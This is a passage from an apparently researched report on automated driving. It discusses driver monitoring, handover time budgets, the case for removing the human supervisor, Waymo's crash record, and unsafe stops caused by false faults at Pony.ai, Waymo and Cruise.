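- **To NHTSA:** require these cars to record whether the system was available and engaged, whether it refused to start, what alerts it gave and what faults it had (H-26-3).
- **To NHTSA:** require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, distinguishes the road from objects in front of it, and gives alerts soon enough to keep looks away short (H-26-4).
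- **To Ford:** make the same improvements to monitoring in its new cars (H-26-5).
- **To Ford:** keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit (H-26-6).

The second recommendation arose because Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a post the driver wrote on an owners' forum.

None of the six mentions mode confusion. Better records would help investigators look for it. Ford's data from the San Antonio trip could not show whether the driver or the car caused each change of mode, and the NTSB did not specifically ask for a record of this.

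The NTSB can't compel anyone to act. It asked for replies within 90 days, but action on its earlier requests has been slow. In 2020 it recommended that NHTSA and SAE International jointly develop a standard for driver monitoring. SAE International never replied. In July 2025 NHTSA told the NTSB that it had enough expertise to write one alone, and that November NHTSA presented early research. Meanwhile, the European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

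### Timed handover at Level 3

In a Level 3 car, Ben could answer his email with a clear conscience, as long as he responded when the car asked for help. A handover runs roughly as follows:

1. The car recognises that it is approaching a limit and requests a takeover.
2. It goes on driving, perhaps more slowly, for a period called the time budget.
3. The driver puts down the phone, looks up, works out what is happening and begins to steer or brake. The time from the request to this first deliberate input is the takeover time.
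4. The driver uses what remains of the time budget to steady the car or avoid the hazard.
5. If the driver never responds, the car may attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE International's definition requires this ability at Level 4 but not at Level 3.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. In one analysis it cites, of 520 cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers of real cars from four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers already watching the road, so an owner absorbed in a film would take longer.

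A designer can't set the time budget by the average, because some people take much longer than others. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average just to make a first input, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a typical skewed curve (a lognormal distribution), about 8% would need more than 7 seconds, the budget researchers have tested most often, and about 1% would need more than 10.

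These drivers weren't under time pressure, however, and people tend to respond faster when they have less time. In another study, drivers took over in an average of 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds to respond, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Drivers who respond quickly to a tight deadline may also respond badly, for example by braking harder than necessary.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adapt the budget to the driver and the situation:

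time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so drivers need most of the budget after they have begun to respond. The car could predict how much time a driver needs from the traffic, the driver's gaze, and whether the driver's hands are free. Liang and colleagues consider this promising but say it still needs testing.

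Giving the driver more time isn't always better, because a driver who is asked to take over too early sees nothing wrong and may take the request for a false alarm. The warning time is also limited by how far ahead the car can recognise a problem. At 130 km/h the car covers about 250 metres in 7 seconds, so it must either recognise the problem from that far away or deal with it alone until the driver is ready.

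With handover by request, drivers therefore don't have to pay constant attention, but they must regain it quickly when asked. It also adds another mode that drivers can confuse with Level 2. Most of the evidence will probably continue to come from simulators because so few Level 3 cars are on the road.

### Rules from the United Nations

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries use to approve new models. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires cars with Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, the driver's eyes are on the road, or both. The car must warn a driver who disengages and stop if the driver doesn't respond. Manufacturers must also provide material explaining the system, although the regulation states that nobody can guarantee that drivers will read or understand it.

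The regulation deals with overreliance more directly than with mode confusion. Its introduction calls for a uniform standard for displays, modes and overrides so that drivers can switch safely between vehicle brands, but leaves others to develop it.

Its definitions show why such a standard would be useful. A system on "stand-by" is switched on but not helping the driver. It may be "passive", meaning it can become active, or "inactive", meaning some condition prevents it from becoming active. A display that showed both as "stand-by" would have the same flaw Eom and Lee found in cruise control, because the driver could not tell whether the system was ready to help.

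The rules are now moving towards requiring less physical involvement from drivers. In June 2026, countries adopted further amendments to Regulation 171, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that Norway welcomed the draft's stronger driver monitoring but objected that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring assistance too close to full automation. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), the European road safety group ETSC described the technology that the changes would allow as risky. A separate proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble highways without asking drivers to hold the wheel.

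These changes make shared steering less useful and increase reliance on the camera. At the same June session, countries adopted a new regulation for systems that do the whole driving task, covering cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185).

### Watching a system that rarely fails

All the Level 2 remedies still require a person to monitor automation that nearly always works. The NTSB cites decades of research in several industries that found people are bad at such monitoring. Their minds wander when nothing happens, and they find other things to do when the automation seems reliable. Drivers learn from experience that the car can handle a straight, quiet road, but even there it may encounter something it can't detect.

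Improving the automation can make this worse. The NTSB cites a study by Reagan and others in which drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer, because the newer one steered for longer without interruption. UNECE acknowledges the same problem in the introduction to Regulation 171.

Suppose a car mishandles a dangerous situation once every 10,000 miles and its driver fails to catch one in 100 of these mistakes. One mistake then goes uncaught every million miles. If the car improves to one mistake every 100,000 miles but the driver, with less to do, misses one in ten, the rate stays the same. If the driver misses half of them, one goes uncaught every 200,000 miles, five times as often as before.

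Good monitoring, shared steering and simpler modes can slow the driver's loss of attention, and using them together would probably prevent some crashes like the one in San Antonio. But the monitoring camera can only keep the driver's eyes on the road. The driver must still recognise a failure they may not have seen in years of driving and respond within a few seconds.

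## What removing the supervisor eliminates

In 2012, Google found that its own employees would not keep watching a car that drove itself well, so it set out to build cars that nobody has to watch. Advocates of driverless design still argue that because people are bad at supervising reliable automation, it's better to remove the need for a supervisor than to keep trying to improve one.

### Google's freeway trial

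That autumn, Google lent some of its self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project. The volunteers drove to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on for that part of their commute. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

The people who tried the technology enjoyed it, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they had promised to watch the road, and they didn't. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published while the project was still part of Google, concludes that people trust such technology very quickly once they see it working.

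Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but two studies discouraged it. In a Virginia Tech study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In an NHTSA study, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, during which a car at 65 mph covers about 1,600 feet. Even a driver who responds in time may not know what is happening around the car. For these reasons, and because it wanted to serve people who can't drive, Google decided to develop cars that would need no human intervention.

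By May 2015, project director Urmson was describing the goal as a vehicle that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving" (*Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*, 2015). Google planned two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car’s Computer Got Smarter In 2015*. Urmson argued there that the more of the driving a car does, the less alert its driver will be, and that untrained people find it especially hard to stay vigilant.

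Google didn't publish how many volunteers took part or how often they looked away, and it had a product strategy to justify. Still, its account is consistent with the research on monitoring that the NTSB cites, and with what the driver in San Antonio did twelve years later.

The trial is evidence about overreliance, not mode confusion. The man looking for his laptop had signed a form stating his job, so he resembled Ben more than Anna. The trial also provides little evidence about timed handovers. Waymo (2020) called the 2012 system Level 3 in its safety report, but Google had told the volunteers to watch the road constantly, as a Level 2 driver must.

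Urmson also wrote of reducing the 94% of accidents he attributed to human error. Driverless cars would not prevent all of those, because software makes its own errors, including some a person would not make.

### Which pathways need a supervisor

Suppose a company replaces a Level 2 car and its driver with a driverless taxi. The loss pathways change as follows:

| Loss pathway | After removal | Reason |
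|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the mode | Removed | A passenger has no driving duties in any mode |
| Accidental override | Removed | The controls are absent or locked |
| Needless takeover | Removed | A passenger can ask the car to stop but can't steer it |
| Missed takeover | Moved | The software must now handle every failure that a supervisor might have caught |
| Phantom braking | Unchanged | The same sensors can make the same mistakes, and nobody on board can cancel the braking |
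| False self-diagnosis | Moved | A false fault now stops the car, where it once led to a needless takeover request |
| Remote error | New | Distant staff now help with problems that a driver would have solved on the spot |

Without a supervisor, nobody can miss a takeover, but the van that Anna and Ben failed to notice would still be stopped in the lane. A driverless car would avoid it only if its software detected it, whereas in a supervised car the supervisor might see the van even if the software failed to detect it.

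The first row also holds only if the car is driverless for the whole trip. The owner of a private car that offers Level 4 on some roads and Level 2 on others still needs to know which is active. Anna could make a worse mistake in that car, because she might go to sleep thinking Level 4 was active when it was Level 2.

Many driverless cars still have a wheel and pedals, so their makers have to prevent passengers from using them. Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, for example, are ordinary-looking Model Ys with the usual controls. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes a reported software lock that makes the car ignore a passenger's pull on the wheel.

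Ignoring a passenger's steering input may not be enough. In the May Mobility crash in Atlanta, the sleeping safety driver's hand seems to have blocked the steering without triggering a takeover. A driverless car therefore needs a steering motor that can overpower a passenger's hand, or a wheel that disconnects from the steering. The objection to such designs in supervised cars is that the driver may need to swerve. This doesn't apply to a driverless car, because nobody on board is responsible for steering.

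Staff still sometimes have to drive such cars manually, so the lock itself creates two modes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, examined 977 incidents that companies reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024 for vehicles designed to reach Level 4. A person was driving manually in 107 of them.

A company can also take the supervisor out of the car but still have someone supervise it from outside. An observer in Austin filmed what he took to be a second Tesla following one of the taxis. BGR mentions claims that safety monitors may have been riding in such cars, possibly able to intervene, but nobody has officially confirmed this.

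### A break-even test

Removing the supervisor prevents some crashes and allows others. To compare them, let *b* be the share of moments that need an intervention, *h* the share of those that the supervisor catches, and *f* the rate of needless takeovers in the remaining moments. As before, C_m is the harm of a missed intervention and C_f the harm of a needless one. Let A be the average harm per moment from accidental overrides, and D the new harm from driverless operation, such as unsafe stops and remote errors. The average harm per moment is then:

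with a supervisor: *b* × (1 − *h*) × C_m + (1 − *b*) × *f* × C_f + A

without one: *b* × C_m + D

Removal pays when the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting the missed interventions that happen either way leaves:

*b* × *h* × C_m + D < (1 − *b*) × *f* × C_f + A

Removing the supervisor eliminates the harm the supervisor was causing, but it also allows the harm the supervisor was preventing and introduces new harm.

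The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real car. Set C_m to 1 and C_f to 0.05, so that a missed intervention does 20 times as much harm as a needless one. The supervisor catches 90% of the moments that need an intervention (*h* = 0.9) and takes over needlessly in 0.1% of the rest (*f* = 0.001). Leave A and D at zero for now. In a million moments of driving, the results are:

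| | *b* = 1 in 10,000 | *b* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moments that need an intervention | 100 | 10 |
| Harm the supervisor prevents | 90 | 9 |
| Harm the supervisor causes | about 50 | about 50 |
| Does removal pay? | No | Yes |

The supervisor behaves the same way in both columns, but because the automation has improved, they now cause more harm than they prevent. The two harms are equal when about one moment in 18,000 needs an intervention.

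The break-even point changes if the supervisor becomes less attentive as the car improves. If *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the break-even point is about 1 in 10,000, so removing the supervisor is worthwhile with a less reliable car than before, which is Google's argument in numerical form.

New harm from driverless operation can reverse the result. In the right-hand column, removing the supervisor reduces harm by about 41 units per million moments, where one unit is the harm of a missed intervention. If new problems such as unsafe stops and remote errors add more than that, the company should keep the supervisor. The reduction also depends heavily on how harmful needless takeovers are. If each does only a hundredth as much harm as a missed intervention, the supervisor causes about 10 units and prevents 9, so almost any new harm would outweigh the benefit of removal.

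The test compares running the same car with and without a supervisor, and can't establish that either is acceptable. A supervisor who is always asleep prevents no crashes and may press a pedal by accident, so the formula favours removing that person even if the car crashes every day. The right response in that case would be to find a better supervisor or stop using the automation.

### The automation has to come first

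The formula assumes that a company can remove the supervisor without changing the rest of the car. This is the main weakness of the argument for removal, because a Level 2 car doesn't work without its driver. The Porsche employees in Schwager and colleagues' study intervened roughly ten times an hour for traffic situations that their cars could not handle, such as red lights. Without a driver, such a car might not get past the first junction, and *b* would be so large that no plausible number of needless takeovers could make removal worthwhile.

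*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction for Tesla's FSD (Supervised). FSD's safety depends on how well the software drives and how well a person monitors it, so evidence that the combination is safe does not show that the software would be safe alone.

Companies make many other changes before they remove the supervisor. Waymo's 2020 safety report lists a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, backup steering and braking, and sensors that cover every direction. Waymo also limits its cars to areas and conditions they can handle. All of these measures would make a supervised car safer too. If a robotaxi crashes less often than a Level 2 car, much of the difference may come from these measures rather than from the absence of a supervisor.

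Waymo also chooses when to remove the supervisor. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company starts with manual driving in each new place, then adds automation with a trained operator on board, and goes driverless only once it judges the system ready. Driverless miles therefore come from the places and software versions in which Waymo already had the most confidence. Comparing them with supervised miles would make removing the supervisor look beneficial even if it had no effect.

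An advocate could answer that deciding to remove the driver forces a company to do this engineering. Ford's 65 mph rule and Uber's one-second delay both relied on a person to act when the automation did not. A company with nobody in the car has to fix such gaps or stay off the road. This seems right about the incentives, and it is probably the best argument for aiming at driverless operation from the start. But Cruise's record in San Francisco suggests that a company with that aim can still remove the driver before the automation is ready.

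### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as reported by Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article. Waymo publishes the underlying figures:

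| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculates the injury figures roughly as follows:

1. It counts the crashes with an alleged injury in the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault.
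2. It works out a human crash rate from police records and mileage data for the same areas, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises that rate on the basis of a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

The third step raises the human crash rate, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, and its reductions in those are at least as large.

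Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate varies much more between the cities than Waymo's does. A single percentage for all cities would not show this difference.

Teoh and colleagues checked the record independently with a different method. They read reports of 736 crashes involving vehicles designed for Level 4 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3% higher than human drivers' rate, but the sample was small. The judgements were subjective and Waymo supplied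 the mileage, but the agreement between two different methods is reassuring.

Waymo's remaining crashes suggest some of the ways crashes can still happen once the supervisor is removed. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

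Harm from phantom braking would show up in that kind of crash, but the figures don't prove that there was any. In 24 of the 48 crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, and in some of the others it had properly yielded to a pedestrian. The figures do fit the expectation that driverless design does least to prevent crashes that begin with a slow or stopped car.

### What the critics say

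Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, is among the critics of comparing Waymo with human drivers. He told Fortune that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so its record partly describes systems no longer in use. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent because its fleet has grown so fast. That makes the record more current, but a new version could still be worse than the average of the old ones, and it would take time for this to show up in the pooled figures.

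Another criticism, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. There is some evidence against this. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, almost the same as the 92% reduction against all cars. Emergency braking is also unlikely to explain a 96% reduction at intersections, since it mainly prevents rear-end collisions.

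The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a driverless service "safe". Fatal crashes, the ones people most want to prevent, are so rare that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

Empty cars explain part of the lower injury rate. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo was occupied. Nobody in an empty car can be hurt, which is a benefit but has nothing to do with how well the car drives. Empty cars can't account for the whole difference, because Waymo's cars also had far fewer crashes that set off airbags.

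Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued, according to Infobae, that dashboards of combined figures can serve as public relations by playing down rare failures and minor incidents. Events this autumn support his argument. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", after three entered an active construction closure and another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so the incidents would not appear in its injury figures, which also exclude freeways.

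Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities. It kept testing on freeways, where it could no longer show that its cars were ready, but with specialists behind the wheel to supervise.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That is a fair summary for the city streets where Waymo operates, but it may not apply to other companies. Most of them can't be checked, because such comparisons need the operator's mileage and few operators publish it (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026).

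Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not isolate the effect of removing the supervisor, because the drivers in the benchmark drove manually rather than supervising automation. The 82% is the combined effect of Waymo's software, sensors, maps, choice of roads and lack of a supervisor. Isolating the effect of removal would require comparing Waymo's driverless cars with the same cars carrying a supervisor.

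### The same system with and without a supervisor

San Francisco provides the nearest thing to such a comparison on public roads. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, calculated crash rates for several kinds of driving in the city, all of it off the freeways:

| Type of driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
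| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Supervised automated cars, four companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

Waymo's driverless crash rate is slightly lower than the supervised one, but 14 crashes are too few to establish a difference, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 24. The supervised row also combines Waymo's cars with those of Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, which were at different stages of development, and covers an earlier period. The driverless cars did more of their driving at night, when there was less traffic. Companies had to report every contact involving a driverless car, while Uber drivers may not have reported all of theirs, so the human rate is probably too low.

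Cruise and Waymo had both removed the supervisor in the same city at about the same time, but Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's. If removing the supervisor were the main influence on safety, their crash rates should have been closer.

Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. The study behind that claim put the human rate at about 65 crashes per million miles, four times the rate Chen and Shladover found for Uber. They suspect the study counted some human crashes twice. Even Cruise's later driverless rates would have looked no worse than human driving against a benchmark that high.

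Waymo's data from Phoenix are better suited to this comparison because they cover one company's system in one area. Schwall and colleagues recorded a single collision in 65,000 driverless miles. That is about 15 per million miles, but with only one event the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 86. The supervised cars had about three contacts per million miles, which is within that range, so the direct comparison doesn't show which rate is lower.

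Waymo's simulations are more informative. Of its 47 contacts, 18 were actual and 29 were simulated, though two of the simulated ones also happened on the road in a milder form. Even if the test drivers had caused every actual contact, they would still have prevented more than they caused, so by this count removing them would not have reduced contacts with the 2019 software. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo, so the test drivers probably caused far fewer. The comparison assumes that the simulations are accurate and that Waymo's list includes every crash that followed a takeover.

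Older figures are consistent with this. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* cites 14 crashes in 2.1 million supervised miles between 2010 and 2016, and a Waymo estimate that seven more would have occurred without the human. Google counted 13 prevented contacts in late 2014 and 2015 alone, so the two figures must be based on different definitions of a crash.

Those test drivers were trained and monitored, and the software was much less capable than today's. The break-even test suggests that the balance should shift towards removing the supervisor as the software improves. It may have shifted long ago on the streets where Waymo now operates, but nobody outside the company can check, because Waymo publishes its mileage only for driverless operation. Teoh and colleagues found 89 Waymo crashes worth reporting to the police, of which 64 happened in driverless operation and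 25 did not, but the 25 cannot be turned into a rate without the missing mileage. They want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

A company could also randomly assign cars with the same software to drive the same streets with or without a trained supervisor. At Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, the experiment would need roughly 70 million miles in each group to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate. If the researchers counted every minor crash, about 3.5 million miles in each group would be enough at the rate Waymo had in San Francisco.

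## Needless shutdowns and unsafe stops in driverless cars

A supervised car that detects a fault in its own systems can hand control to the driver, but a driverless car has to handle the fault itself, usually by stopping. If the detection is false, the stop is unnecessary. Even when the fault is real, stopping in a dangerous place may do more harm than the fault would have.

### How a car decides that it cannot continue

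The decision goes roughly as follows:

1. The car checks itself many times a second. It may compare two estimates of its own position, for instance, or confirm that each sensor is still sending data.
2. When a check fails, the software puts the fault in a class according to how much of the driving it affects.
3. The software chooses a response to suit the class of fault and, in better designs, the surroundings.
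4. The car carries out the response with whatever equipment still works, then waits for staff to clear it or collect it.

Companies define their own classes, but a simple scheme might look like this:

| Example of a fault | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One of several cameras is dirty | Drive, with less margin for error | Carry on, perhaps more slowly |
| The main computer fails and a backup takes over | Drive for a short distance | Pull over |
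| The car can no longer detect the road ahead | Brake | Stop in lane |

A car may also stop when nothing is broken, because it has had a collision, reached the edge of its permitted driving area, or lost contact with the company's computers.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in lane, because the traffic behind doesn't have to find a way round. But to pull over, the car has to keep driving, perhaps across another lane, and detect what is beside it. The faults that most impair the car tend to leave it unable to do this, so it has to stop in lane.

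### The price of a false fault

As with a supervisor's takeover, responding to a possible fault is worthwhile only if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it does. The following figures are illustrative. They set the harm of carrying on with a real fault at 100 and assume that the response prevents all of it:

| Response | Harm of the response | Worthwhile if the fault is real with a probability above |
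|---|---|---|
| Hand over to an attentive supervisor | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Stop on a quiet street | 1 | 1% |
| Stop in a freeway lane | 50 | 50% |

With an attentive supervisor on board, engineers can set the self-checks to react to very slight evidence of a fault, because a needless handover usually does little harm. If they keep the same settings after removing the supervisor, the car will stop in live lanes for faults that almost certainly don't exist. The table also suggests that a car should have much stronger evidence of a fault before stopping on a freeway than on a side street, unless it can reach a shoulder.

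Even a very reliable check will produce false faults in a large fleet. A check that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour. If it wrongly reports a fault once in a billion runs, one car will have a false fault about every 28,000 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day drives 30,000 hours a day, so it will have about one false fault a day from that check alone, and each car has many checks.

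Engineers can reduce the number of needless shutdowns by requiring a check to fail several times in a row. Requiring three failures instead of one would delay the response by only a fifth of a second in this example. This filters out random glitches, but it may not prevent shutdowns caused by a coding error that gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Pony.ai's rounding error

On 28 October 2021, a coding error shut down a driverless car that the robotaxi company Pony.ai was testing in Fremont, California. Pony.ai described the shutdown in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the form that companies file with NHTSA when they recall vehicles.

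During a test run, a diagnostic check on the car's location compared figures that should have matched and found a tiny difference caused by rounding. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits, so two calculations that ought to agree can differ slightly. In many programming languages, for example, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. If those were distances in metres, the error would be far smaller than an atom. Programmers usually handle this by treating two numbers as equal when they are close enough.

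Pony.ai's check instead classified the difference as a location mismatch and shut down the whole driving system while the car was moving. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a small street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt, and the crash damaged only the car and the sign.

Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected vehicles the next day. It did not file the recall until March 2022, after NHTSA told the company that it believed the software had a safety defect. Later that month, NHTSA opened an audit of whether Pony.ai had reported the crash promptly and accurately. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) confirms that the car was in driverless mode and lists a first report 15 days after the crash and three more over the following weeks.

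Shutting everything down while the car was moving would have been a poor response even if the mismatch had been real and the car had been wrong about its position on the map. Its cameras and other sensors could presumably still have detected the median, and it could have braked while steering along the road. The remedy in the recall report changes how the check treats rounding errors. The report doesn't mention any change to what the car does when a check fails, although a safer shutdown would also have protected the car against later coding errors.

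A supervisor might have prevented the crash. Drivers of real cars in Liang and colleagues' review took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond, and a supervisor that quick would have had about a second left to steer away from the sign. A supervisor who took 2.72 seconds, the average in the wider research, would have hit it.

### Waymos that stopped in the wrong place

Pony.ai's car hit something because nobody was driving it. Waymo's cars more often come to a controlled stop, and the danger comes from other vehicles. The 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, each of which injured somebody or set off an airbag, happened over what were probably more than 100 million miles. They break down as follows:

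| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

Most of the 48 crashes don't suggest a mistake by the Waymo. In some, it was waiting at a junction or yielding. In 13 others it was moving, and in four more it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger. When the Waymo did contribute to a crash, it had nearly always been too cautious, stopping where it shouldn't have or staying there too long. The only clear candidate for the opposite mistake, too little caution, was in Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a child near a school at drop-off time. It braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, but perhaps should have been going more slowly to begin with.

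The worst of the unsafe stops began with a routing error. On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles entered the freeway and drove around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup in the next lane. The pickup went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

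The car had reached the limit of where Waymo allowed it to drive, and nothing in Understanding AI's account suggests that it had broken down. Waymo was already testing other cars on freeways at the time. Nobody outside Waymo can say whether this car could have driven safely to the next exit, but continuing slowly with its hazard lights on might well have been less dangerous than stopping where traffic joining from the ramp would meet it almost at once. Better still, the car could have checked that it was allowed on the freeway before it took the ramp.

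In early March 2026, a passenger in Miami described a similar stop on Reddit. Construction had affected the route, and the Waymo reached the edge of its geofence, the digital boundary of its service area. It braked abruptly, stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp, and stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. Several cars had to swerve, but nobody crashed. Waymo told the Miami New Times that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence".

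The length of a stop matters because every vehicle that approaches a stopped car has to avoid it. On US 101, five vehicles came upon the stopped car in 138 seconds, about one every 28 seconds, and the fifth crashed. At that rate, nearly 100 vehicles would have had to get round the Waymo in Miami. A stop that is fairly safe for one minute may not be safe for 45, so a car that stops in a bad place needs a way to leave.

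In two other crashes, a vehicle ran into a Waymo that may have braked needlessly. Waymo attributed one stop to "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In the other crash, the car began to move, stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo gave no reason. These stops seem similar to the phantom braking that Tesla drivers complained about, except that the Waymos had no driver who could override the braking by pressing the accelerator.

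In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, caused harm by not moving after a collision. A teenager had opened the door and got out while the car was travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. It isn't clear that the car could have avoided hitting him, but an ordinary driver would have heard him shouting and moved the car.

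These cases come from Waymo's own reports and from passengers, and Understanding AI's judgements about who was at fault are necessarily subjective. The review also leaves out incidents in which nobody was injured and no airbag deployed, so the Miami stop was not among the 78 crashes, and nobody knows how many similar stops there were. The review would likewise leave out a car that drove through a hazard and avoided a serious crash by luck.

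### Cruise's pullover

The Waymo car in Scottsdale may have stayed put because of the earlier Cruise crash. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers probably studied that crash and may have made their cars less likely to move after a collision.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing a junction in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which also hit her, ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then set off again to pull over, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

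Cruise commissioned two reports, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel about its dealings with regulators and one from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, about the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
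| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, meant to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

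The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Exponent's analysis, the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

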